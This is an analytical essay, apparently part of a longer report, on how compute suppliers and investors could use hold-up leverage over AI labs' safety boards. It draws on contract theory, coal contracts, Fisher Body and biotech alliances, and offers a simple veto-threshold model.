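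Bargaining power between lab and supplier also shifts as a project proceeds. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that capacity under contract differs from capacity with power, permits and a connection. Before construction, a supplier has little to lose and can still build for someone else. It is most exposed after it has spent the money but before the lab moves in. Once the lab is running its products there, a sudden break would hurt both. A lab that wants its supplier to accept a safety policy, such as a right to delay a launch, would do best to ask before moving in.

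### How the fear of hold-up reduces investment

The harm described so far is a transfer of money from one company to another. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that expecting such a transfer also does damage, because it discourages worthwhile investments. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), two firms sign a contract that can't cover everything, each invests, and they then bargain over what the contract left open. Both know all the facts by then, and bargaining costs nothing, so they always agree on the best use of what they have built. But each firm has to share the gains from an investment it paid for alone.

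Suppose a lab is deciding whether to adapt its code to a supplier's chips. The work costs 45. It adds 70 in value if the lab stays with this supplier, or 10 if the lab takes the code elsewhere, and the supplier gains nothing without the lab. The investment is worth making because it produces a joint gain of 70 − 45 = 25 if the lab stays.

Once the lab has spent the 45, it can't get the money back, and the two sides bargain over the 70. If they fail to agree, the lab gets 10 and the supplier gets nothing. Agreement therefore adds 60. With equal bargaining power they split that amount evenly, so the lab gets 10 + 60/2 = 40 and the supplier gets 30. The lab can foresee that it would spend 45 to receive 40, so it doesn't adapt the code, and the joint gain of 25 is lost.

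Now suppose the code would be worth 30 elsewhere.

| | Worth 10 elsewhere | Worth 30 elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra value from staying together | 60 | 40 |
| Lab receives | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Supplier receives | 30 | 20 |
| Lab's profit after paying 45 | −5 | 5 |
| Does the lab invest? | No | Yes |

In general, if the code is worth *v* with this supplier and *w* elsewhere, the lab receives (*v* + *w*)/2. With the figures above, it invests if *w* is more than 20. The lab never leaves in either case, so the code's value elsewhere matters only because it improves the lab's position in the negotiation.

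The supplier also does better when the lab can leave more easily. Its share in the table falls from 30 to 20, but it would never have received the 30, because the lab wouldn't have invested. This may help explain why Amazon is making its chips work with standard software, although the simpler explanation is that customers want software they already know. A lab can also improve its alternatives by developing its own chip. The Information reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considers its chip, Jalapeño, better than Nvidia's Blackwell. If OpenAI can obtain enough Jalapeño chips, it could get better terms on the chips it still buys from other suppliers.

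A supplier can also pay for the investment in advance. In the example, any payment between 5 and 30 would leave both sides better off than if the lab did nothing. Hart notes that this works only if the contract can describe the investment well enough to be enforced. A supplier can check whether a lab has moved a model to its chips, but would find it much harder to check whether the lab had put its best engineers on the job.

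A lab has less reason to invest when it also needs a third company's cooperation. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef who could spend 100 learning a cuisine that a wealthy yacht passenger would value at 240. If the chef needs only the passenger's agreement, he expects half the value, or 120, and the training is worthwhile. If the skipper owns the yacht and must agree too, the chef expects a third, or 80, and doesn't train. A lab that needed a separate chip designer's cooperation as well as the cloud company's would face the same problem. Even if its code were worth 30 elsewhere, it would receive only 30 + 40/3, or about 43, and wouldn't spend the 45.

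These figures show the direction of the effect and are not a forecast. Labs have in fact adapted their systems to particular chips. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic runs Claude for customers on two generations of Trainium. The hold-up model can accommodate this if the code is valuable enough elsewhere or if Amazon has paid part of the cost in some way, but that flexibility makes the model hard to refute. Hart has doubts about it too. Later theorists devised contract terms that should let fully rational parties avoid the hold-up problem, but he knows of nobody who has used them. He concluded that people aren't fully rational and moved on to a different model.

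### When the supplier wants a decision instead of money

The example treats the lab as a business bargaining over money. A safety board would care more about a demand to release a model sooner, drop a restriction on its use or move researchers from testing to product work.

The theory allows for such demands, since in Grossman and Hart either firm's owner can give up a decision that the contract left open in return for a payment. A lab's release date could be such a decision. Instead of cash, the supplier could offer a lower price or earlier access to new chips. Hydari and Muzaffar point out, about companies that rely on AI agents, that the stronger party can change what a deal is worth without changing its main terms. A cloud company, for example, might promote a rival's models more heavily.

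In the earlier case, the code is worth 30 elsewhere, the lab receives 50 and the supplier receives 20. If an early release is worth 16 to the supplier, and the lab's board would accept it for anything over 10, the two sides have an extra 6 to share, and equal bargaining gives each of them 3. The lab releases early and receives 63 in money, 10 of which compensates it for giving up the delay. The supplier receives 7 in money and an early release worth 16. An investigator who looked for hold-up in the lab's bills would find that the lab's terms had improved.

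But the board in this example agreed to a trade it preferred. If it had valued the delay at 18, more than the early release was worth to the supplier, it would have kept the delay and paid the usual 20. In this version of the model, a stronger supplier gets more money but doesn't change the decision. This is a serious objection to the idea that hold-up weakens a board.

The objection fails if the lab can't afford to pay. Suppose it can spare only 5. The supplier would rather have an early release, which is worth 16 to it, and can threaten to end the relationship unless it gets one. If the lab gives in, it is left with 70 − 18 = 52, which is more than the 30 it would get if the relationship ended. So the board gives up a delay it values at 18 for a release the supplier values at only 16. The lab could offer to pay later, but the supplier may not believe it. Hart describes a similar result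 by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which an investor's pursuit of profit destroys something a manager cares about, such as a vision for the company, and the manager is too poor to buy the investor off.

A lab's spare cash therefore matters to its governance as well as its finances. At the prices Anthropic proposed in November 2026, its share sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. That money would let Anthropic refuse many demands, although the sum is small compared with the $475 billion in cloud commitments that Kahn reports.

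Even a rich lab could strike a bargain with a cloud company that is bad for everyone else. Hart applies his theory to private prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring unqualified guards because the contract leaves the quality of staff largely open. The government is a party to that contract and can bargain for better guards, but the people whom a hastily tested AI model might harm take no part in the negotiation between a lab and a cloud company. Their interests count only as far as the lab's board considers them, and a board that undervalues safety will give up too much of it.

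A supplier that owns part of a lab has a reason to use its leverage to influence the lab's decisions rather than to extract money. If each dollar Microsoft extracted from OpenAI lowered OpenAI's value by a dollar, a 27% stake would lose about 27 cents in value. Pushing for an early release that brought in revenue for both companies would not have this drawback. The motive remains even when the shares are non-voting, as they are for most of Anthropic's strategic partners.

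### What would count as evidence

Proving such a concession would require evidence that the supplier made its wishes known, that the lab stood to lose something specific by refusing, and that the board then changed its mind. Emails, board minutes and sworn testimony are the best sources. A public announcement that the lab has released a model and renewed its cloud contract proves very little, because labs routinely do both.

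If hold-up is at work, a lab's concessions to its supplier should cluster when the lab has most to lose, such as shortly before a contract renewal or a large delivery of chips, and become rarer once it has a working alternative. The analyst could also compare decisions that matter to the supplier with similar ones that don't. A lab would deserve a closer look if it kept to its testing schedule for models it sells only directly, but repeatedly shortened the schedule for models its cloud partner was waiting for.

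Competition is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. A lab may release a model early because another lab is about to, and its supplier may welcome the release without having influenced it. The most informative cases are therefore those where the supplier and the lab's own sales staff want different things. A sales team wants to offer a new model on every cloud, while the supplier may want it only on its own. A supplier might also ask a lab to stop research that would help the lab's models run on a rival supplier's chips. If the lab agreed to either request, got nothing of similar value in return and had no good alternative at the time, hold-up would be a reasonable explanation. If it refused and the supplier renewed the contract on ordinary terms, the supplier either had less power than the lab's investments suggested or chose not to use it.

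## Checking the contract's safeguards against the record of other industries

A lab has the most bargaining power before it commits to a supplier, so that is when it should negotiate limits on what the supplier can demand later. But the supplier also wants protection, and a clause that protects one side often makes the other easier to exploit.

### Eight safeguards and how they fail

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Whom it exposes | How it can fail |
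| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long term: price and quantity fixed for years | Whichever side has sunk money into the deal | Whichever side could later get a better price | The contract has a gap, for example over new chips, or is about to expire |
| Take-or-pay commitment: payment for a minimum quantity, used or not | The supplier | The lab, if demand falls | The lab can't pay |
| Exclusivity: the lab deals with one partner only | The partner | The lab, which gives up its alternatives | The partner can't supply enough |
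| Right of first refusal: the supplier may meet a need before the lab goes to a rival | The supplier | The lab | The two sides disagree about what counts as meeting the need |
| Milestones: the investor pays in installments as the lab reaches targets | The investor | The lab, which spends in expectation of the next payment | The investor judges its own case, or the target rewards haste |
| Non-voting shares | The lab's board or trust | The investor | The investor has leverage from another contract |
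| Ownership cap: a limit on one investor's share | The board and the other shareholders | The lab, if it needs more money from that investor | The investor gets votes or vetoes that the cap doesn't count |
| Hostage: something a side loses if the relationship ends | The other side | The side that gives it | The giver sells it, or the holder profits from a breakup |

Take-or-pay commitments can weaken a lab's bargaining position by making it too expensive to switch suppliers. Suppose a lab has promised to pay supplier A at least $10 billion a year, and supplier B offers to do the same work for $7 billion. Switching would save the lab $3 billion if it hadn't made the promise, but now it would have to pay both companies a total of $17 billion. The commitment protects A against the risk of an empty data center, but it leaves the lab with no practical alternative for that work until it ends. A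 knows this when the two negotiate over anything the contract left open, such as who gets the newest chips first. A fast-growing lab has more leverage because it can give B all the work it adds above the minimum.

A right of first refusal can discourage rival offers, even though it seems milder than exclusivity because the lab may still go elsewhere if its supplier says no. A rival has to spend time and money preparing an offer, knowing that the present supplier will probably match any offer worth having, so some rivals won't bother. The lab also needs a deadline for the supplier's answer and a definition of what counts as meeting its need, since capacity that arrives in nine months is little help to a lab that needs it next month.

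Payment milestones can directly affect a safety board's decisions. If an investor will pay a lab $5 billion only if it releases a new model by June 30, a board that wants three more months of testing must give up the money or ask the investor for an extension. A milestone tied to completing the tests would put much less pressure on the board.

A good "hostage", Williamson's 1983 term for a kind of contract safeguard, is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. A termination fee fails this test. If a lab must pay its supplier $10 billion to leave, the supplier might profit from service so bad that the lab leaves. A data center built for one lab is a better hostage, because the supplier loses if the two split and the lab gains nothing from that loss.

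A supplier's stake in a lab also serves as a hostage, because the supplier loses money if it harms the lab's value. A 5% fall in the value of its Anthropic holdings would cost Amazon about $12 billion. But the stake doesn't deter Amazon from pressing for a profitable early release, and the same is true of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. A stake also stops working as a hostage once the supplier can easily sell it.

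### Long contracts in the coal industry

Long contracts are among the safeguards best supported by evidence from other industries. In theory, the owner of a power plant built beside a mine, like the one in Hart's example, should want a long contract. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. He found that the two sides committed themselves for longer at signing when their relationship-specific investments were more important, and he considered this strong support for the theory.

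This pattern alone doesn't prove that the investments caused the long contracts. A utility that wants a 20-year deal for some other reason may then feel safe enough to buy equipment suited to one kind of coal. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, got around this problem by studying the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which affected how American utilities bought coal. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among those a law affects with the change among others over the same period. The results broadly supported the theory's prediction about what happens to contracts when investments become less specific.

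Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, also found mostly what the theory predicts, though at least one of their results went against it. In that region of Wyoming and Montana, contracts ran longer where mines had made specific investments in their reserves and where utilities had built generating units for a particular coal.

So exposed firms do seem to choose longer contracts, but a contract's length doesn't show whether it stopped either side from exploiting the other.

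Power plants are also a loose parallel for labs because a plant can burn similar coal for decades, while a lab will want better chips within a few years. A very long contract could secure a lab's supply but leave it running old hardware. So we should expect labs' chip contracts to be shorter than coal contracts, even when the labs are just as exposed to hold-up.

Comparing one lab's contracts with each other is more informative. If labs behave like coal utilities, they should make their longest commitments to the suppliers they would find hardest to replace. Anthropic's SpaceX deals, with their 90-day notice periods, don't seem to fit that pattern, unless Anthropic can use the capacity without adapting much to it. Anthropic may also have needed capacity quickly and been unable to get better terms.

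### What happened at Fisher Body

The evidence for the case that made hold-up famous is much weaker than the evidence from coal. In the account by Klein, Crawford and Alchian, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years. This exclusivity protected Fisher, which had to pay for specialized equipment, and a price formula was supposed to protect General Motors. Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than either company expected.

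Fisher's contract paid it the cost of each body plus a markup, so higher costs meant higher profits. At a 20% markup, for example, every extra $100 of cost would have added $20 to profit. According to the usual story, Fisher took advantage of this by putting its plants far from General Motors' assembly plants and using inefficient methods. General Motors supposedly ended the abuse by buying Fisher in 1926.

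Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, called this tale factually incorrect. In 1926 General Motors acquired only the 40% of Fisher's shares it didn't already own. Coase also denied that Fisher had put its plants in the wrong places or chosen inefficient methods. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also pointed out that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and found that the two companies had based their dealings on trust.

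The critics have several other explanations for the merger. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), a blog post that summarizes them, reports that Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber thought it improved the coordination of production and inventories, while Helper, MacDuffie and Sabel thought it helped the companies learn from each other. The sociologist Robert Freeland argued that the merger made General Motors more vulnerable, because the company then depended on the personal skills of the Fisher brothers, who could demand more in return for staying.

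Coase renewed his attack on Benjamin Klein in 2006 and, according to *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), essentially accused him of making up the story to fit the theory. Benjamin Klein replied with new evidence to argue that Fisher had held up General Motors in 1922, four years before the merger, as Peter Klein described in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007).

Coase helped make the example famous. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that economists had shown little interest in it until he discussed it at a conference at Yale in 1987. He said that many years earlier he had considered hold-up as the reason for the merger and rejected it, because he thought contracts could generally deal with the threat.

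The dispute over Fisher Body discredits the simple story of an independent supplier that abused its contract until its customer bought it. The logic of hold-up still stands because it doesn't depend on that case. Klein's 1922 version is still possible, but it would be evidence against the idea that owning shares prevents hold-up, because General Motors already owned 60% of the company that was supposedly exploiting it.

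The dispute is a warning against treating a merger as evidence of hold-up. The critics believe that the 1919 contract worked well enough and that the companies merged for other reasons. But a supplier can exploit a cost-plus price, even if Fisher never did. If a lab's compute contract passes the supplier's costs on to it, an analyst should check who decides how much to spend and whether the lab can inspect the accounts.

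### Biotech firms that ran short of money

A young biotech firm resembles an AI lab more closely than a car company does, because it has valuable knowledge, large research bills and a partner that is usually much richer. In a typical alliance, a pharmaceutical company pays for research and gets rights to the resulting drug. The contract also allocates control rights, such as the right to manage the clinical trials or to end the project.

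In 1994, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole worked out who should get these rights. Suppose a project is worth 100 if the biotech firm controls it but only 80 if its partner does, because the biotech firm works harder when it is in charge.

| | Biotech firm in control | Partner in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biotech firm receives | 50 | 10 |
| Partner receives | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Control is worth 40 to the biotech firm and 20 to the partner. The biotech firm should therefore buy it, at a price somewhere between the two. If the firm has only 5 in the bank, it can't, and the partner keeps control of a less valuable project. (The figures are invented.)

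In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) examined 200 alliances signed between 1980 and 1995 and counted how many of 25 control rights each contract gave the company paying for the research. Poorer research firms tended to give up more rights. The number given up had a correlation of −0.21 with the research firm's cash, and almost the same correlation with its total assets. In supplementary regressions, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity, in 1995 dollars, was associated with about one fewer right given up. But these regressions explained at most 10% of the variation between contracts, so a firm's finances are a poor guide to any single deal.

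Better technology didn't necessarily help firms keep their rights. Among firms with few financial resources, those with more patents related to the alliance gave up more rights. A stronger patent position went with keeping more rights only among richer firms. Lerner and Merges note that this doesn't fit Aghion and Tirole's model and raises doubts about whether the alliances were designed to maximize value. It suggests that an excellent model is not enough to protect a lab's rights if the lab is short of money.

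The right to "shelve" a project was probably the most common control right. For each of the other rights, at least 86% of the alliances that gave it to the paying company also let that company shelve projects. The next table shows which other rights the company had in the alliances that let it shelve projects.

| Right of the paying company | Share of these alliances |
| --- | --- |
| Market the product alone | 82% |
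| Manage clinical trials | 56% |
| Hold equity in the research firm | 49% |
| Delay scientific publications | 33% |
| End the alliance without cause | 31% |
| Have a seat on the research firm's board | 20% |
| Suppress scientific publications | 17% |

Most of these companies had a great deal of control without sitting on the board. An analyst who looked only at a lab's directors could easily miss this kind of influence. Publication rights like these in a lab's contract could let a partner hold back research on the dangers of a model it was selling.

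One of Lerner and Merges's case studies describes ALZA, a drug delivery company that in January 1978 had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. In return for its help, the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, a veto over alliances with anyone else, and preferred shares. It could convert those shares into 53% of ALZA's equity, but until then they carried 80% of the votes. Checking an ownership cap therefore means counting votes and convertible shares as well as ordinary shares.

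Even with all these rights, Ciba-Geigy struggled to run ALZA. The researchers went around its middle managers or ignored instructions. Ciba-Geigy gave up in November 1981 and sold its shares back. A lab's owner, like a safety board, can have legal control and still be unable to direct the lab if the people who do the work won't cooperate.

ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. It feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic had nearly run out of money and then demand concessions. So it sold shares to the public first, in May 1991, and announced an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow in December. It kept many control rights, including an equal role in planning American marketing. A lab could likewise raise money before it renegotiates with its main supplier.

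A third firm, Repligen, kept control over manufacturing in its 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly. In return it accepted a lower royalty than the two sides had first considered, although it could also sell the drug to Lilly for more than it expected to spend making it. The royalty alone therefore doesn't show everything Repligen got from the deal. Lilly extended the project in June 1995 and canceled it three months later because its priorities had changed. Repligen's control rights were useful while the alliance lasted, but they couldn't prevent Lilly from leaving.

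### Alliances signed when outside money was scarce

A biotech firm's bargaining position also depends on whether other investors will fund it. *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) examined 200 alliances and found that small biotech firms seemed more likely to fund research through alliances when they could raise little money on the stock market.

Lean periods are a useful test because a single biotech firm has no influence over the market. If partners get control in those periods merely because the firms are short of money, the projects should suffer. Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, the working paper behind the article, found that alliances signed in a lean period that gave most of the control to the corporate partner were significantly less successful than others. The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an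 excerpt from a 2022 book on the industry, adds that alliances from lean periods were less likely to produce an approved drug.

It is less clear how much the market affected who got control. According to the same excerpt, partners got more control rights when funding was scarce. Lerner and Merges, however, found almost no correlation between the total number of rights given up and the amount biotech firms had recently raised from the public. They did find that when money had been plentiful in the previous quarter, the paying company got fewer of the five rights that covered managing the alliance, including clinical trials, manufacturing and marketing.

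Perhaps the firms that accepted such terms in a bad year had weaker projects, which would have failed under anyone's control. But Lerner and Tsai also found that these alliances were disproportionately likely to be renegotiated if the market improved. Weak projects alone wouldn't explain that, but we would expect it from Aghion and Tirole's model, since a firm that can raise money can afford to buy back control. The renegotiations may have been partly about dividing the money differently, though, so they don't prove that the original division of control caused the failures.

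Labs that raise tens of billions of dollars are in a very different position from ALZA, whose cash would have lasted about two weeks. Their bills are also larger, so how long they could keep paying if new money stopped is a better measure than how much they raise. Based on figures from Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's suppliers could together charge it about $6.9 billion a month in 2027 if SpaceX delivers in full. The planned share sale would cover eight or nine months of those charges without any revenue, and Anthropic has a great deal of revenue. Its position therefore looks much more like ImmuLogic's than ALZA's.

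However, money may protect a lab less than it protected ImmuLogic. A biotech firm could sell shares to replace much of what a pharmaceutical company gave it. During a chip shortage, a lab with plenty of cash might still be unable to buy the compute it needs. Several sources of funding also help less if they are the same companies that supply the compute, because a lab that quarrels with one of them could lose both its funding and its compute from that company.

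Biotech alliances also differed in that the Food and Drug Administration had to approve a drug no matter who controlled the alliance. An impatient partner could choose which drug to pursue, but it couldn't sell an untested one. For some decisions about releasing an AI model, the lab's own board may be the last check. The biotech studies also measured success by the projects' commercial and medical results, so they can't show whether a partner's control makes a research firm less careful.

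An analyst could test the parallel by checking whether labs give up more control in contracts they sign when money or chips are scarce, then try to reopen those contracts when conditions improve. If the parallel holds, contracts signed in good years should also last longer without changes.

### Start-ups that accept a corporate investor

A start-up may also have to decide whether to take money from a company that could copy its technology. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt studied when start-ups take this risk, using data on 701 American technology start-ups and 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. All the start-ups had raised money from professional investors, so most could probably have avoided corporate ones, but 55% accepted a corporate investor at least once.

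The researchers tested whether start-ups were more likely to take on a corporate investor when they needed more resources and when they could better protect their technology. They estimated how much the probability rose when each factor increased by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between funding rounds.

| Factor | Increase in probability |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the funding round | 10% |
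| Need for manufacturing capacity | 4% |
| Later funding round | 4% |
| Strength of trade secrets in the industry | 2% |
| Strength of patents in the industry | No significant effect |

Start-ups mostly turned to corporate investors when they needed a lot of money. Waiting until the later rounds also helped them keep their independence, because by then a start-up usually has a finished product and settled plans, which are harder for an investor to influence, and its earlier investors can help it resist pressure. One venture capitalist warned that a start-up that takes corporate money too soon "becomes a development arm for the corporation."

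These results show when start-ups agreed to take the risk, but not whether secrecy or waiting protected anyone, because the study didn't follow what the investors did afterward. The measures of secrecy and patents also came from a 1994 survey and described whole industries, so they can't distinguish a careful start-up from a careless one in the same industry.

The need for money was the strongest factor in the study, and labs need far more of it than these start-ups, whose average round was about $4 million. It is therefore unsurprising that labs accepted cloud companies as investors. OpenAI did so in 2019, three years before it released ChatGPT, so it had less of the protection that comes from waiting. Secrecy is also harder for labs, since a cloud company that runs a lab's models may learn more about them than an ordinary shareholder would. Even perfect secrecy would protect only the technology,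 because a supplier can put pressure on a board over a model's release date without knowing how the model works.

The study's interviews also suggest that an investor who accepts non-voting shares may not be making a concession. Many corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they preferred not to have a seat on the start-up's board. A director has a legal duty to the start-up that could conflict with the investor's own strategy, so an investor without a board seat can pursue that strategy more freely. One corporate investor said that its stake in a start-up had given it leverage in contract negotiations with the start-up and a say in product development.

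Cloud companies could have similar reasons for accepting non-voting shares in a lab, though they may also want to avoid trouble with merger regulators. Such shares stop an investor from voting out directors, but the investor may still have influence in other ways. An analyst would need to check whether it can send an observer to board meetings, what information the lab must give it, which decisions need its consent, and whether the supply contract depends on its goodwill. Some investors in the study gave up such advantages voluntarily. One competed for start-ups by promising not to ask for exclusivity or unusual rights to information, which suggests that a lab with several eager investors can get those promises in writing.

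## Predicting when a board's legal powers lose force

A board with the legal power to stop a launch may be unable to use it, either because the directors know too little to object or because they fear the consequences. Two papers co-written by the economist Philippe Aghion cover part of this problem. One explains how a boss loses control to better-informed subordinates, and the other explains when control should pass from a founder to an investor. Neither deals with a supplier that has no right to overrule a board but can punish it for a decision, so predicting that case takes additional reasoning.

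### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

Labs differ in how much formal authority they give their boards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies. OpenAI's policy lets its board reverse a decision and order a different course. Anthropic's board approves the company's safety policy and receives reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards, but has no designated risk committee. In most cases, chief executives kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

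In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss oversees a subordinate who is looking for a project. Each of them may find out what the possible projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favorite and she approves it, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. Suppose the boss is informed 30% of the time and the subordinate 80%. The boss then actually decides in only 30% of cases, although she has the legal right to decide in all of them. The subordinate decides in 70% × 80% = 56%. In the other 14%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

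Aghion and Tirole found that a boss loses more control if she has many subordinates to supervise or must decide quickly. When a product will soon be obsolete, a long investigation uses up much of its useful life, so she makes only a cursory check. A part-time board reviewing an AI model that rivals may overtake within months seems to be in a similar position. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's may tell her less when she can overrule him. A board with a strong veto could therefore hear less about a model's dangers than one that only gives advice.

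One of their footnotes suggests a remedy. The boss in the basic model approves blindly because even the subordinate's favorite project is better for her than no project. If some projects would seriously harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that the proposed project isn't one of them. A lab's board could likewise block releases by default until it sees test results. The directors wouldn't need to understand the AI model as well as the engineers do, but they would need evidence they could check.

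A board can fail to act because it lacks information, even if it doesn't depend on a supplier. A board that does depend on one may know what it wants to do and still be afraid to do it. Better reports from management would fix only the first problem, so an analyst needs to find out which one kept the board from acting.

### Control that shifts with a firm's finances

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) ask who should control a project when the investor cares only about money and the founder also cares about something else. In *Financial Contracting*, Hart (2001) illustrates the problem with a founder who owns 10% of a project and gets a personal benefit worth 100 from continuing it.

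| | Continuing loses 200 | Continuing loses 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder's net gain from continuing | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 8 = 92 |
| Investor's loss from continuing | 180 | 72 |
| Better for the two together | Stop | Continue |
| What the founder would choose | Continue | Continue |
| What the investor would choose | Stop | Stop |

If the founder is in control and continuing the project would lose 200, the investor can make both of them better off by paying the founder between 80 and 180 to stop. If the investor is in control and continuing would lose only 80, the founder would have to pay the investor at least 72 to continue it. A founder with no money can't do that, so a worthwhile project ends.

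Aghion and Bolton's solution is to make control depend on events. The investor takes control when pursuing money alone does little damage to what the founder cares about, and the founder keeps control otherwise. Ordinary debt can work in roughly this way. A creditor has no vote while the firm pays its bills, but can seize assets or push the firm into bankruptcy if it stops paying.

Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the theory's main result holds only under an additional condition. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, admitted that the model is too abstract for practical use. Letting control depend on performance protects a successful manager from being held up by the investor, but Yerramilli (2011) found that a manager who keeps control because of good early results can also hold up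 the investor by refusing to close a failing firm.

Real contracts do shift control with performance. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 young companies. Some contracts gave investors control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. Investors took full control of firms that did badly and gave up most of their control rights in firms that did very well. Hart points out that Aghion and Bolton's model allows this pattern but doesn't require it. He suggests the pattern exists because founders would have little reason to work hard if success meant losing their jobs.

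Bolton also recalls that the first version of the model left out personal benefits. The founder and the investor disagreed only about which risky investments would succeed. Colleagues almost unanimously advised a change, but the discarded version may suit AI labs better, because a safety board and a cloud company can both want a lab to prosper and still disagree about how dangerous a model is. In that version, the founder tries to keep control where the disagreement is greatest. For a lab's board, that probably means control over the most capable models, which are also the ones a supplier most wants to sell.

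Venture capital contracts transfer the legal right to decide, so a lawyer can find the shift by reading the contract. A lab's board, by contrast, can keep all its legal rights while those rights become harder to use. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes the ability to influence a company's policy from the ability to control it. It accepts that a company's dependence on an investor or a supplier of compute can give that investor or supplier either ability, even without votes. After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

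The decision is good evidence that dependence brings influence, but it concerns commercial policy and provides little evidence about safety. Under European merger law, dependence alone has seldom been enough to establish control. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the minority shareholders in earlier cases of economic dependence usually had significant shareholdings, whereas Microsoft's stake gave it no governance rights until it gained a board observer.

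### From dependence to a powerless board

Pressure on a board is easiest to recognize when the supplier openly threatens to cut off capacity, refuse to renew a contract or stay out of the next funding round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. A supplier can also apply milder pressure, such as delivering chips late and blaming a shortage.

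A supplier's offer to hire the lab's staff, like Microsoft's in November 2023, may be more dangerous to a board than a threat to withdraw compute. By hiring the staff, the supplier gains a research team instead of just losing a customer. The board is left with legal control of a company with few employees. The offer works only if the staff want to leave, so a board with their support has much less to fear.

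A supplier may get a seat on the board, whose holder can vote but owes legal duties to the lab, or the right to send a nonvoting observer. An observer hears about a proposed delay before the board has decided on it, which gives the supplier time to object and shows it which directors are in favor. A supplier without a seat may still have influence. The CMA found that Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit under the 2019 and 2021 agreements but never used it. Microsoft had the right to an observer only from December 2023 to July 2024, yet by its own account it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

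Dependence can also change who has power inside the lab. In Nienhüser's diagram of resource dependence theory, an organization's environment affects how power is distributed within it. That distribution affects which executives are chosen and removed, and the executives affect what the organization does. A chief executive who gets on well with the main supplier becomes harder to dismiss, even if the supplier has never commented on the possibility.

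Finally, directors may not use their veto because they foresee how the supplier would react. They might vote for a launch they have doubts about, or keep the question off the agenda. The supplier makes no threat, and may not know that the board considered refusing.

### A threshold for using the veto

The rule below, for when a safety board will defy a supplier, is original and deliberately simple. Let *B* be the harm that a veto avoids, after subtracting the ordinary cost of delay. Let *p* be the chance that the supplier withdraws because of the veto, and *L* the loss to the lab if it does. The board uses its veto if

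*B* > *p* × *L*

The board measures both *B* and *L* by what matters to it, so *L* includes the safety research the lab could no longer do. If *B* is 30 and *L* is 100, the board acts if *p* is below 30/100 = 0.3. A second supplier that could take over much of the work might cut *L* to 40, and the board would then act if *p* was below 30/40 = 0.75.

Poor information and dependence make each other worse. Suppose the directors believe a model has a 30% chance of causing harm worth 100, so *B* is 30. If a reassuring report from management lowers their estimate to 10%, *B* falls to 10. With *L* at 100, a 10% chance of losing the supplier is now enough to stop them from acting.

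Aghion and Tirole describe a similar problem for a boss who can stop a project only after it has started. Because stopping it is expensive, she does so only when the project would be very bad for her. Expected retaliation by a supplier has the same effect on a board, which still acts on serious objections but drops minor ones. A supplier can therefore weaken a board without being able to ruin the lab. If the supplier would almost certainly answer any veto with late deliveries that did the lab 15 units of harm, the board would still use a veto worth 30 units but give up one worth 10.

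The relevant value of *p* is the one the directors believe. A bluff can therefore stop them, and directors who underestimate the danger may act and then lose their positions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and most of the directors responsible had left the board within two weeks. The rule predicts whether a board will use its veto, but not whether the decision will last. It also leaves out the directors' personal worries, such as lawsuits and their reputations.

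### When a supplier's threat is believable

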